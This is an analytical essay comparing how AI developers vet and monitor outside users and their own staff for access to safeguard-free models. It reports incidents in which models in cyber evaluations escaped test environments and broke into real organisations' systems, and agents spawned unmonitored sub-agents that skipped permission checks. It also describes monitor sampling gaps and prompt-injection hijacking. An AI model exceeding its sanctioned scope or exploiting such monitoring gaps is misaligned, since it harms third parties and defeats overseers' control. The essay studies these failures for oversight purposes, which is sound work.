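None of the ten controls checks the employee's character or history. The list concerns the technical protection of weights, so Anthropic may well do such checks without mentioning them there. Some indirect evidence suggests that it does. Anthropic has tried to align its security program broadly with several standards, among them ISO 27001, whose controls include background checks on job candidates. But broad alignment doesn't commit the company to every control, and a check at hiring wouldn't necessarily be repeated when an employee later asked for a helpful-only model.

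Anthropic has measures against insider threat, the risk that someone with authorised access misuses it, or is deceived or coerced into doing so. Its security team monitors for malicious insiders as well as outside attackers. But its stronger security standard does not cover "sophisticated insiders", meaning anyone who has persistent access to systems that process model weights or can request time-limited access.

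Under this definition, an employee whose job lets her ask for access counts as sophisticated even if she has no unusual skill. Anthropic therefore doesn't claim that its technical controls would stop the people closest to the weights, and much depends on whether it has chosen trustworthy people. According to rud.is, in August Anthropic still excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats it claimed to protect against, and maintained that no frontier AI developer could yet defend against them. It has published less about how it chooses these people than about any other part of the process.

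Stricter vetting of outsiders could make employee vetting more important. In the August report, as rud.is describes it, Anthropic expects the incentive to steal weights to grow as other ways of getting an unrestricted model become more expensive, partly because of tighter customer verification. The same reasoning applies to employees. If a criminal group or a foreign government can no longer get through a trusted-access program, it has more reason to bribe an employee or get its own candidate hired. A company that tightens its vetting of outsiders may therefore have to tighten its vetting of employees to keep the risk from its staff from rising.

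Vetting also can't protect either group from prompt injection, in which an exempt user's agent might read a web page containing hidden instructions and start working for whoever wrote them. Neither a clearance nor a hiring interview would help, because the user has done nothing wrong. Anthropic considers it extremely unlikely that anyone would get meaningful help with a biological weapon this way. According to rud.is, it argues that criminals already have a strong motive to build a system for hijacking agents, which would give them free computing for ordinary work, yet no large system of this kind is known to have succeeded. This is only partly reassuring, because a terrorist would perhaps need only one hijacked agent, while a business would need a great many.

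### How much the silence means

OpenAI's guide to Daybreak covers customers and doesn't explain how the company's own researchers get reduced refusals. They might go through an equivalent of Red or just ask a manager. The guide also doesn't state whether OpenAI runs background checks, has an insider-threat program or screens employees again before giving them a helpful-only model.

A company has good reasons to keep some details of its staff vetting secret, since a full account of how it screens recruits would help anyone trying to get a spy hired. The lack of published detail doesn't show that employees go unchecked. But the same argument for secrecy applies to outsiders, and for them Anthropic publishes the general criteria while withholding the details. It could do the same for staff without telling an infiltrator much.

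A company that hasn't described its screening may not have good screening. Anthropic left the vetting of its contractors to outside vendors, and The Next Web reports that Anthropic later found many of the vendors' processes inadequate. Anthropic had not considered those contractors a source of risk in its February assessment.

The exempt life sciences company and Anthropic each select their own employees, but Anthropic reviews the life sciences company before accepting its judgment and has published the outline of that review. The public would need a comparable account of Anthropic's own hiring, from Anthropic or an outside auditor, to tell which company's employees faced the harder test.

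In the table, "documented" means the company has described the main content of a check. "Partly documented" means it has described only some of the content, or the check covers only some of the people. A check marked "unknown" may well exist.

| Check | Anthropic: outsiders | Anthropic: staff | OpenAI: outsiders | OpenAI: staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Partly documented | Unknown | Partly documented | Unknown |
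| Personal background | Partly documented | Unknown | Partly documented | Unknown |
| Risk from the intended work | Partly documented | Unknown | Partly documented | Unknown |
| Login and device security | Partly documented | Documented | Documented | Unknown |
| Approval by another person | Documented | Partly documented | Documented | Unknown |
| Extra screening for the least restricted models | Partly documented | Unknown | Partly documented | Unknown |

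## Reasons, limits and records

Vetting only settles whether a company trusts an applicant. The company must also decide whether the applicant needs an exemption, what the exemption should allow and how closely to monitor its use. Anthropic and OpenAI have published at least an outline of how they handle these decisions for outsiders. For employees, most of the evidence comes from two surveys and from Anthropic's accounts of things that went wrong.

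### The reason for access

Anthropic's test of "legitimate business needs" requires the applicant's work to depend on the exemption, so an interest in biology or a good reputation isn't enough. Anthropic hasn't published how strong the need must be. A drug company that loses one answer a month to the classifiers has some need, but much less than one that can't use Claude for its main research.

On 19 November 2025, Anthropic switched large organisations to individual exemptions. Before then, an accountant at an exempt drug company could have had the same access as its virologists, although only the virologists had a reason for it. The change reduces the number of exempt people, and so the total risk if nothing else changes. It also takes access away from the people who would learn most from an unrestricted model, since virologists already know much of what the classifiers block.

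It's unclear who decides whether an employee has shown a need. If the customer's managers do, they may approve nearly everyone who asks, because a refusal slows their own project while the risk of misuse falls mostly on the public. The ceiling of 10,000 exemptions at one life sciences company could reflect a very large research staff or a fairly generous standard for need.

Anthropic's own red-teamers and classifier builders have at least as good a reason for access as these customers, but Anthropic hasn't said whether each of them has to show that reason. If the company gives a whole team helpful-only models because some members need them, it treats its staff the way it treated large customers before November 2025.

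In security work, a job title doesn't show whether somebody has a good reason, because the same attack is a routine test on the tester's own network and a crime on anyone else's. OpenAI said in May 2026 that to widen access it needed more confidence about who was using a model, which systems they were targeting and whether they had authorisation. An OpenAI employee testing the company's own network could easily meet all three conditions. An employee measuring a model's attack skills on a simulated network doesn't need permission to attack that network, and the main danger is that the model reaches systems outside the simulation.

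### What verified users still can't do

OpenAI blocks fewer requests from verified users but keeps some limits. Under the rules it described in May, approved defenders could use GPT-5.5 to find and rank software flaws, analyse malware, reverse-engineer compiled programs, write rules for detecting attacks and check that a patch worked. OpenAI still blocked help with stealing login details, hiding from a network's defenders, keeping access to a system after breaking in, deploying malware and attacking systems that belong to others.

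Limits on tasks are useful because they still apply when vetting fails. A criminal who got through the identity check would have had the model's help with finding a flaw, but not with breaking in or staying hidden. He might have managed those steps with another model.

Some honest testers need the blocked steps too, since a penetration test often involves breaking in. OpenAI offered them GPT-5.5-Cyber, which it had trained mainly to be more permissive and did not expect to be much more capable. It required stronger verification for access, monitored for misuse and limited customers to approved uses. OpenAI has since reorganised the program into the Blue and Red tiers, so the list of blocked tasks may have changed.

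A helpful-only model has no built-in list of this kind. To limit what an exempt employee can ask, the company would have to run a classifier on her conversations with the model, or write a rule and check that she follows it. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have published such a task limit for staff.

Anthropic limits its staff in other ways. According to Mowshowitz, it first deployed its strongest internal model, known only as Model 2, in parts of the company with better controls. In a security effort that began in April 2026, Anthropic also reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold model weights or customer data. Someone who loses standing access presumably has to request it when she needs it, which gives a colleague the chance to ask why. These measures restrict where a model runs and who can reach its weights, but they don't address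 what an employee with access to a helpful-only model may ask it.

### Two surveys of the companies

In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce risks from advanced AI, published companies' answers to a survey about their internal use of models. One question was about the safeguards they require when they deploy their most advanced models broadly among staff, and companies could select several options. One option was restricting helpful-only models and granting access only for a limited time, to staff who apply with a legitimate research need. Another was logging all inputs and outputs from internal use and keeping them for at least 30 days.

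Three companies answered: OpenAI, Elon Musk's xAI, and Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer that now calls itself Z.ai.

| Safeguard for internal use | Zhipu AI | xAI | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protections against misuse while the model runs | Selected | Not selected | No direct answer |
| Helpful-only models only for staff with a research need, for a limited time | Selected | Not selected | No direct answer |
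| Logs kept for at least 30 days | Selected | Selected | No direct answer |
| Analysis of all internal use for abnormal activity | Selected | Not selected | No direct answer |
| Live monitoring that can change suspicious outputs | Selected | Not selected | No direct answer |

By its own account, xAI kept records but set none of the listed limits. It also had no formal risk management requirements for internal deployment. Logs could help it investigate an employee afterwards, but they wouldn't stop someone with no research need from using a helpful-only model. xAI may still have restricted who could use one, because the option combined a restriction, a time limit and an application, and a company with only two of the three couldn't truthfully select it.

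Zhipu selected every safeguard on the list, but it also reported less stringent risk management for internal deployments than for external ones, in areas such as cyberattacks and models that scheme against their developers.

OpenAI referred to its Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities. It wrote that models at the "Critical" level would need extra safeguards during development, whether or not it released them, and that it had no such models. It had none in 2025, but it has since rated both of its Astra models Critical for cyberattack. It now monitors GPT-6 Astra's work inside the company, which is consistent with its earlier answer. OpenAI didn't say in that answer whether its researchers have to apply for a helpful-only model or how long they can keep it.

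In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute published answers to the same question from a wider survey that also included Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The text version has four answers for the five companies, and only OpenAI's can be clearly matched to a company. OpenAI again pointed to its framework. Two other companies selected the restriction on helpful-only models. One of them also selected protections against misuse while the model runs, and the other also selected logging for at least 30 days. A fourth company replied that its safeguards depended on the product, the classifier, the type of harm and the use.

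None of the November answers matches what Zhipu or xAI selected in July. Only one company left the question blank, so at least one of those two must have changed its answer within four months. Its practices may have changed, or a different employee may have filled in the form and read the options differently. The survey doesn't show which happened, so there is reason not to rely heavily on any single answer.

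The survey answers are also self-reported, and a selected option doesn't show how a rule works in practice. Even Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, a far longer self-assessment, missed the contractors who had been working without classifiers for months. The 2025 surveys predate the models that worry security experts most, so some of the companies have probably tightened their rules since.

Two companies reported that staff who want to use helpful-only models must apply, give a reason and accept a time limit. The first two conditions resemble what Anthropic asks of outsiders. The time limit goes further than Anthropic's public description of its biology exemptions, which doesn't mention an end date. If the two companies follow the rule they reported, their staff must meet a standard of justification about as demanding as the published one for outsiders.

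### Who the monitors suspect

Anthropic monitors how exempt customers use its models. It also pays outside firms to search hidden parts of the internet for stolen access keys, especially keys from exempt organisations.

By August 2026 Anthropic was moving towards keeping exchanges with its most capable models for 30 days, rud.is reports. A single request in a cyberattack or weapons project can look harmless, and the pattern only shows when someone looks at many requests together. Anthropic had already used this method to catch several attacks in which someone used a stolen account or key against the customer it belonged to. Anthropic expects a weapons project to take months, so 30 days of records wouldn't cover all of it, but they would probably include enough exchanges to show a pattern.

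Some customers don't want Anthropic to keep their exchanges. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a system that combines zero data retention with automated monitoring for misuse. This system might catch misuse as it happens, but without stored text, nobody could later search the exchanges with a better detector, as Anthropic did with the contractors' transcripts.

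Anthropic also monitors its staff's use of AI agents, but for a different purpose. According to the passages that Mowshowitz summarises, the monitoring is meant to catch agents that deceive users or seriously violate their intentions, sabotage a task, weaken Anthropic's security or try to avoid observation. Claude models read some of the exchanges, a second stage filters out false alarms, and researchers then review about 50 cases a week by hand. As of Anthropic's August risk report, this monitoring was only partial.

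In nearly all of these cases, the concern is that the model will misbehave. If an employee asked a helpful-only model for instructions for making a weapon and got them, the model would have done what she intended, so a monitor designed to detect disobedient models might well not flag the exchange. It would be more likely to catch an employee who used an agent to weaken the company's security, because the monitors are designed to detect that damage whether the model or a person intended it. With customers, Anthropic's published concern is that the person will misuse an obedient model. The two kinds of monitoring are therefore hard to compare, and wider coverage of staff wouldn't by itself give Anthropic the same assurance about staff as it has about customers.

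Anthropic's security team separately watches for malicious insiders, but the company hasn't published whether this includes monitoring employees' exchanges with models. The contractor episode gives a reason to doubt that it does. According to The Next Web, the setting that turned off blocking and the logging of suspicious exchanges was one Anthropic had meant only for internal use. Any employee whose traffic carried that setting presumably went without both too.

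Before its models can greatly speed up AI research, Anthropic wants to reach what it calls an "eyes on everything" state, in which it logs all critical AI development and uses AI to search the logs for concerning behaviour by humans as well as models. This would bring the monitoring of staff much closer to that of exempt customers. In August the company reported some progress, which Mowshowitz considered marginal.

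A staff member of METR, an outside nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks in February and March 2026 attacking the existing system and found several new weaknesses. Anthropic had fixed some of them by August, rud.is reports. None was as severe as the weaknesses Anthropic already knew about.

### An agent without a record

In its August report, Anthropic also described an incident in which it had no record of what an employee's agent did. According to rud.is, which gives the fullest account, the employee had given the agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Neither Anthropic's logging nor its automated monitoring covered this employee's AI use.

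The agent started other agents to help with the task. Because of old, unrevised instructions, it started them with a setting that lets an agent act without asking for permission. They were also outside the monitoring. Anthropic found out about them because one deleted a large number of computing jobs.

Anthropic believes that the agent was trying to delete only its own jobs and made a mistake, but it can't confirm this because it has no monitoring record. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that the employee meant harm. But if an agent had quietly copied a file, on its own or on an employee's instructions, there might have been no sign at all. The company would probably have caught misuse by this employee only if the misuse broke something.

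It is unclear from the accounts whether these agents ran on a helpful-only model. They lacked permission checks, which limit what an agent can do on a computer, but an agent can run without those checks on a model that still refuses to discuss pathogens. The incident therefore isn't direct evidence about exemptions, but it shows that Anthropic had no record of one employee's use of AI in one of its most sensitive environments, where a record would have been most valuable. Anthropic's exempt commercial customers have no access to such a cluster, and the company reports monitoring their use. Claude Gov users are the exception among outsiders, because Anthropic didn't monitor them either.

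Anthropic has since added controls that it thinks would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping the permission checks. In August its monitoring still didn't cover all employees or all use of sensitive clusters. Two weeks after the report, Anthropic announced that it had extended monitoring to most internal use of frontier agents.

### The evaluation incidents of 2026

Anthropic wrote its clearest rule covering both staff and outsiders after a series of cybersecurity tests went wrong. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw. They then got into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data.

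Anthropic responded by searching about 141,000 transcripts from its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July, describes three cases in which a Claude model reached the internet during a test and broke into an organisation's real systems. In August, while collecting material for METR, the company discovered a set of transcripts that the search had missed, and found a fourth case in them. The fourth case dated from January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

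The company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, including some from training and from tests unrelated to security, for signs of internet access. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The search found the four known cases again and no others of similar or greater severity.

The same outside partner built all four tests. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration left the connection open. In one case, the fictional target had the same name as a real website. As usual in such tests, the models ran without their cyber safeguards.

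Anthropic was better placed here than with the deleted jobs because it had kept the transcripts, so it could work out what the models had done and notify the organisations affected. But it did not find the January break-in until seven months later. It had monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but usually it had only run automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards.

Sampling is a poor way to find rare events. If a company reviewed a hypothetical one in a hundred transcripts, the chance that its sample would include at least one of four incidents would be 1 − 0.99⁴, or about 4%. Sampling is more likely to detect sustained misuse because it involves more exchanges.

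US Representative Greg Casar had demanded information about the first three incidents. In a follow-up letter, Rep. Casar's office (2026) listed questions that Anthropic had failed to answer fully, including which models, tests and dates the search had covered. Anthropic had also not fully answered whether it could affirm that the three incidents were the only ones, and the January case showed that they were not.

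AISI's incident, in which models acted against real people and organisations, had a different cause. AISI had deliberately enabled internet access, which was standard in its cyber tests at the time but no longer is. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 acted beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs.

### One set of precautions for both groups

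After these incidents Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models, and briefly paused its own. On 31 August it published practices for organisations that test such models with reduced cyber safeguards, and asked all of them to commit. Outside testing then resumed. Anthropic said of the practices that "we are adhering to them internally as well", which is the clearest published case of the same rule applying to staff and outsiders.

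The practices address most of the faults behind the incidents.

| Practice | What the tester should do | Fault in the incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Use a hardened test environment with no internet by default, keep access keys outside it and verify the setup before every evaluation | A partner's environment was online by mistake, and AISI's was online on purpose |
| Checks beforehand | Have the model look for ways out under close supervision, and confirm that the task is solvable | A faulty prompt led agents to treat AISI's task as unsolvable within its limits |
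| Stated scope | Name the targets, permitted actions and network limits in every prompt | Claude's instructions wrongly described it as offline |
| Live monitoring | Have a monitor follow the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, alert a person and end the run if it leaves the scope | Anthropic had mostly reviewed a sample of transcripts afterwards |

The advice on stating the scope is to tell a model not to access the internet, instead of telling it that it has no access. The instruction still makes sense if the model discovers a working connection. A model that was told it had no access may conclude that everything it finds online is part of the simulation. Anthropic thinks something like this contributed to the break-ins.

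The model first looks for weaknesses in the configuration of the test environment, then tries to escape, with orders to stop and report if it succeeds. Testers should run this check without internet access and ideally inside a second isolated environment. Since an evaluation can involve thousands of runs, Anthropic recommends testing the environment at length before starting.

An Anthropic employee and an outside evaluator who both measure the attack skills of the same unreleased model should take the same precautions. On this narrow point, Anthropic holds staff and outsiders to nearly the same procedures.

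Anthropic has also published some evidence that it follows the practices itself. It built a classifier that detects attempts to escape from a test environment, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human. It moved its high-risk internal cyber tests to stronger isolation. When it ran monitors over recent internal evaluations, it found no model that had broken out of its standard test environment to reach forbidden outside resources. It did find misconfigurations that models had used, though none had compromised an outside system. Anthropic's staff had evidently made some mistakes of the same kind as the outside partner's, with less serious results.

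This evidence concerns isolation and monitoring. Anthropic hasn't published comparable evidence that its staff confirm every task is solvable or state the scope in every prompt. METR was due to review the incidents independently, but a review of past incidents wouldn't necessarily check whether staff follow the new practices.

The two groups also differ when a test needs internet access. An outside evaluator has to work with Anthropic to determine whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that leaves its scope. For an internal test, Anthropic would presumably make that judgment alone. A second organisation might notice a risk that the first had missed or wanted to overlook, but the published rule doesn't provide for one when employees run the test.

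The practices also have a narrow scope. They apply in full to partners who run cyber evaluations with their own test environments or agents, but not to customers who use safeguarded models such as Fable 5. Anthropic was still developing separate guidance for partners with access to Mythos 5, which also runs without cyber safeguards. The practices do not cover biology or an employee's everyday use of a helpful-only model.

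Even within cyber testing, the practices rely on the tester being honest. They don't specify who may run a test, what reason she must give, when her access ends or how long records must be kept. The tester also writes the scope that the monitor enforces. If an employee or evaluator listed a real company's network as a permitted target, the monitor might raise no alarm while the model attacked it. Isolation from the internet would hinder her only if someone else controlled the connection.

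## Who counts as an insider

A company with different access rules for staff and outsiders has to decide who counts as staff. Checking the payroll is quick, but people the company doesn't employ do a lot of the work on its models. They rate answers, look for dangerous abilities and try to break safeguards, and some need access that the public lacks. AI agents now do part of this work too.

An employee is the easiest case because the company interviews her, pays her, usually supplies her laptop and can dismiss her. In the October 2024 plan that described vetting for outside partners, Anthropic also proposed several clearance levels for employees, detailed permissions for each role and training on insider risk.

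An individual contractor has her own agreement with the developer, which chose her directly, and she may work beside employees on the same systems. A vendor's worker is further removed, because the developer pays another firm to choose and supply the workers and may never learn their names. Both groups are called contractors, but who chose the person matters a great deal for vetting. Neither half of Anthropic's plan clearly covers a vendor's worker, who isn't an employee with a role or a partner with a purpose of her own.

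A company can also define insiders differently for different rules. Anthropic's definition of a sophisticated insider depends on access to systems that process model weights, so it probably excludes a vendor's worker who only chats with a model. The table compares three other possible tests.

| Person or system | On the developer's payroll | Uses its internal systems | Can use a model without classifiers |
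|---|---|---|---|
| Employee | Yes | Yes | Some can |
| Individual contractor | No | Often | Depends on the job |
| Vendor's worker on Anthropic's feedback platforms | No | Only the platform | Yes, until April 2026 |
| Evaluator working inside the company | No | Some of them | Depends on the test |
| Exempt scientist at a drug company | No | No | Yes |
| AI agent working for an employee | No | Yes | Depends on its settings |

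The definition in the last column matches the actual danger most closely. But it groups the drug company's scientist with exempt employees, so a company that adopted it would have little need for a separate staff rule.

### The gap in the biological classifiers

Anthropic trains its models partly on human feedback, which it collects by having people talk with a model and rate its answers. In May 2025 the company deployed its first model with blocking classifiers against biological weapons. The Next Web reports that from then until April 2026, those classifiers did not run on any traffic through the company's human-feedback platforms.

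The cause was the internal-use flag, which turned off both the blocking and the logging of suspicious exchanges. Reviewers received no alerts, and someone had to search the raw transcripts to find a suspicious exchange afterwards.

Roughly 50,000 people had this access and generated about 133 million exchanges, an average of 2,660 each. The vast majority could hold open-ended conversations rather than only rate a fixed set of answers. The models presumably still refused much of what they had been trained to refuse, so these people had less access than an employee with a helpful-only model, but about as much as an exempt customer.

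Anthropic says that many of the vendors that screened these workers "did not have screening processes capable of stopping even CB-1 threat actors". CB-1 appears to be the less demanding of the company's two chemical and biological weapons scenarios, in which individuals or small groups with limited resources seek a known kind of weapon. Anthropic concedes in a footnote that before April 2026 such a person could probably have got a job at one of its vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough.

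The flag exempted about five times as many people as Anthropic's biggest deliberate grant, which gave a vetted customer up to 10,000 exemptions. The comparison is a little unfair, since 50,000 is presumably everyone who worked on the platforms over eleven months, and many may have stayed only briefly. But the customer may also have had fewer than 10,000 exemptions, which would make the gap larger.

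The missing controls probably mattered more than the size of the group. Suppose, as in the invented example, that each person has a one in 100,000 chance per year of attempting misuse. If controls stop 90% of attempts by 10,000 exempt outsiders, 0.01 attempts per year get through. With the same chance and no working controls, 50,000 people would produce 0.5 per year, fifty times as many. The larger group accounts for a factor of five and the missing controls for a factor of ten. The true ratio would be smaller if vendors supervised their workers at all closely.

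### What the review could find

When Anthropic later searched the raw transcripts, Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 1,197 of them as high risk, and employees read some of these.

| Origin of the transcript | Flagged as high risk | Number that employees read |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams | 757 | Not reported |
| Red-teaming exercises | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
| Everyone else | 62 | 62 |

The readers found no clearly concerning misuse and only a handful of potentially dual-use conversations, meaning the information in them could be used for harmless or harmful purposes.

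This is fairly good evidence about the ordinary feedback workers. A worker who used the gap for a long weapons project would probably have left several flagged transcripts, and employees read every one in that group. Anthropic also argues that the gap is very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. That argument is weaker, because a patient person can spread a project over many short conversations, and the average worker had thousands of exchanges.

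The evidence about the red-teamers is much thinner, although Anthropic named red-teaming as the job an attacker could have taken. Red-teamers are assigned to ask a model for dangerous biology, so an infiltrator's transcripts might look just like an honest tester's. Employees read 30 of the 378 transcripts and found nothing concerning. By the 3/n rule, that result is compatible with up to about a tenth of the total, or 38 transcripts, being concerning. There may well have been none, but a company trying to rule them out could have read the other 348 without much work.

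The search selected transcripts by subject, and people who build biological classifiers or test models for dangerous knowledge have to write about that subject. The 757 transcripts from Anthropic's own teams are therefore no sign that employees misused their access.

### Why Anthropic revised its February rating

In February 2026, nine months into the gap, Anthropic rated the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". It listed manual vetting of users exempt from the classifiers among the protections behind that rating. This was accurate for the users Anthropic knew were exempt, but tens of thousands of others were also exempt at the time, and only the vendors had vetted them.

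Anthropic now rates the February risk as low instead of very low, even though the review found no clear misuse. It raised the rating mainly because the gap revealed a weakness in the assessment itself, which the review did not address. The February report was meant to cover Anthropic's activities as a whole, including models that it ran only internally, but it had not treated the feedback platforms as a possible source of risk. Since the company had overlooked something this large for this long, it had probably overlooked other things too. Anthropic says the discovery made it think other, similar problems were more likely.

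Mowshowitz thinks this is the right thing to worry about. If someone told him they had got past the classifiers, he would think there was a good chance they had gone around them without a jailbreak. Participants in a jailbreak bounty can't find such a route, because they attack classifiers that are running.

The revision is modest. Anthropic had already described the risks in all of its main categories as low when it concluded in February that its work passed a cost-benefit test, so the new rating doesn't by itself overturn that conclusion. The new rating does matter for assurance parity, because Anthropic had poor grounds for confidence about these 50,000 people in February, even if every one of them was honest.

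Better reporting would help only if the company counted the right people. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, a proposal by the think tank IAPS, would have developers write a risk report whenever they deploy a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. The report would include indicators of insider threat, submitted mainly to regulators in confidence. A developer that counted only employees as insiders could fill in the report honestly and still leave out a vendor's entire workforce. A regulator would do better to ask how many people can use the model with safeguards off, whoever employs them.

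### The key to Mythos Preview

In the second case, some contractors did break the rules. After an outside tip in April 2026, Anthropic confirmed that a few workers at data-labelling vendors had obtained an access key and used models outside their assigned work. One of the models was Mythos Preview, then among Anthropic's most capable. The company was withholding it from general release and sharing it through Project Glasswing.

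This route stayed open for several weeks, and for about two of them it gave access to Mythos Preview without biological classifiers. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it. Nobody obtained model weights or customer data, and according to rud.is, the access ran through the vendor's environment, not the service that customers use. Anthropic reviewed the logs and judged the risk low. Mowshowitz agrees that weapons work was unlikely and would worry more about distillation, in which someone uses one model's answers to train another.

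A news report from the same month may describe the same event. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that members of an online forum had been using Mythos Preview regularly, though not for cybersecurity, according to a person who supplied screenshots and a live demonstration. One member worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's environment and had no indication that the activity had gone further. The two accounts agree on the model, the month and the vendor environment but differ on the people involved, and nobody appears to have confirmed that they describe the same event. If they do, some of the users did not work for Anthropic or any of its vendors but knew somebody who did.

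The incident with the key is better evidence of insider threat than the classifier gap, because the workers with the key had some authorised access and went beyond it. The workers on the feedback platforms had been given too much access but, as far as anyone has found, didn't abuse it. The workers with the key were a few people among tens of thousands, and vendors had chosen them. Their conduct is a reason to scrutinise vendors' workers more closely, but it is almost no evidence of how Anthropic's own employees behave.

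### A configuration error or a policy

A defender of Anthropic could reply that the classifier gap has no bearing on whether staff and outsiders face the same test. Nobody at the company appears to have decided to give 50,000 vendors' workers models without classifiers. A setting was applied to the wrong traffic, and Anthropic closed the gap, searched the transcripts and published the results. On this view, the gap was a failure of the company's controls rather than evidence of its policy on access.

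This reply is right about intent, and it would be unfair to cite the gap as Anthropic's considered view of whom to trust. But Anthropic chose several of the conditions that made the error so large. It relied on vendors to screen the workers, apparently without checking that the screening was adequate. It also built an internal setting that removed both the blocking and the record of what the classifiers would have blocked. An exemption requires removing the blocking, but it's hard to see why it would often require removing the record. A red-teamer's traffic would set off constant alarms, but the company could store them without having someone read each one.

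The way the company grants exemptions also affects how far a mistake can spread. Anthropic introduced individual exemptions in November 2025, while the gap was open, and wrongly approving one would have given access to one extra person. The internal flag seems to have worked for any traffic that carried it, so a single mistake exempted everyone on a platform. An internal category can therefore give access to people whom nobody vetted as insiders or decided to admit. Exemptions tied to named people, with an end date, would have made an error of this size much less likely.

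It is unknown how common such errors are at other companies. Anthropic says it publishes these failures partly so that other developers will check for the same gaps. According to The Next Web, no rival has published anything comparable about its own safeguards. Other companies may have the same problem without knowing it if they haven't searched their transcripts.

### Evaluators who work inside

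A seconded evaluator is paid by one organisation while working inside another. The METR staff member who spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring was in a similar position. Anthropic left that system's specific weaknesses out of its public report, so this outsider probably knew more about how to evade the monitors than most employees.

Other METR staff had far less access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal version of the August report and called their review relatively lightweight. They began before Anthropic announced broader access for independent evaluators, and they expect different terms in future. Neither "METR evaluator" nor "contractor" describes a particular level of access, so a sensible rule would have to depend on the particular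 engagement.

Secondment can also leave a gap in vetting. The host may assume that the evaluator's employer has checked her, while the employer assumes that the host will run any checks its systems require. Anthropic's arrangement with its vendors went wrong in roughly this way. The host can close the gap by finding out what the employer checked and doing the rest itself.

Treating evaluators as staff would solve the vetting problem but make them somewhat less independent. Anthropic had the right to veto the METR review or redact any part of it. Jurkovic and colleagues report that the company redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions. But an evaluator bound by the same duties as an employee may be unable to publish a finding the company dislikes. Evaluators can meet the security requirements for employees without accepting an employee's obligations to the company, and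 their contracts should separate the two.

### Agents acting for an employee

AI agents are the least typical insiders, because they can have an insider's access without being hired. Anthropic already counts AI systems as insiders in its plan to log all critical AI development, where it says it wants to detect concerning behaviour by "humans as well as AI systems themselves".

Some agents have very broad access. Anthropic gave an instance of Mythos 5 access to internal Slack channels, documents and the company's code so that it could check a draft of the misalignment section of the company's August report. The model's review, finished in 24 minutes, disclosed that senior people had disagreed about whether to raise the risk rating and criticised Anthropic for withholding an informative incident. METR's reviewers assessed the same section with only the report, so on this task the company's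 own model was much more of an insider than the outside experts were.

None of the checks that outsiders face fits an AI agent well. It has no passport or employment history, and the nearest equivalent is an alignment evaluation of the model it runs on. Its reason for access comes from the employee who gave it the task. If she has an exemption, her agent may be able to use it for hours while she does something else, even though the reviewer approved only her judgment.

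How closely Anthropic monitored an agent also depended on where it ran. As of July 2026, the company's monitors checked every output with extended reasoning from its most common agent tools, at least for most internal users. They sampled only 0.2% of other internal traffic in which a model used tools, and rud.is notes that the incidents in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests all occurred in this sampled traffic. If the monitor picked each step independently, there was an 18% chance that it would check at least one step of an agent that took 100 harmful ones. Anthropic has since widened its monitoring, but until then the same employee could have had one agent monitored closely and another hardly at all.

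Agents can also start other agents, as happened before computing jobs on one of Anthropic's clusters were deleted without monitoring. A rule that exempts named employees therefore has to specify whether their agents inherit the exemption, and whether those agents can pass it on.

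## What safety frameworks and laws require for staff

Anthropic and OpenAI each publish a safety framework that sets out which dangers the company tests for and what it will do when a model becomes capable of them. Neither framework requires an employee to pass the test that an outsider must pass for an exemption, nor do the AI laws of California, New York and the European Union. Anthropic came closest between October 2024 and February 2026, when one rule covered both its staff and its trusted outsiders. Most of the rules for staff aim to stop people from stealing a model's weights or to catch a model that acts against its developer, and neither aim covers an employee who asks an obedient helpful-only model for something dangerous.

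### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2026

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, listed "misuse by internal users (compromised or malicious)" among the risks of deploying a powerful model. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels. The third, ASL-3, included models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, and its deployment rules applied both inside and outside the company.

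Those rules set an admission test for outsiders but not for staff. Anthropic could give a few outsiders access to dangerous capabilities if it had vetted them and they had a "legitimate and beneficial use-case" that couldn't be separated from those capabilities. Its example was a small group of cancer researchers whose organisations had strong security. Anthropic would log all internal use, including red-teaming and training, keep the logs for at least 30 days and monitor them for harmful use. It planned to monitor outsiders as well.

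The 2023 rule never applied to an ASL-3 model because Anthropic rewrote the policy in October 2024, seven months before it first released a model with ASL-3 protections. The new version required access controls and monitoring for both staff and trusted outsiders, but Anthropic could choose different controls for each group. Anthropic's summary of the change doesn't mention a minimum period for keeping records.

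The older wording might have helped in the case of the contractors who worked without biological classifiers. Anthropic kept their transcripts but had no alerts, which would have clearly broken the 2023 rule. It seems to have broken the looser rule too, but a company can more easily overlook a general duty to monitor than a specific duty to monitor all internal use.

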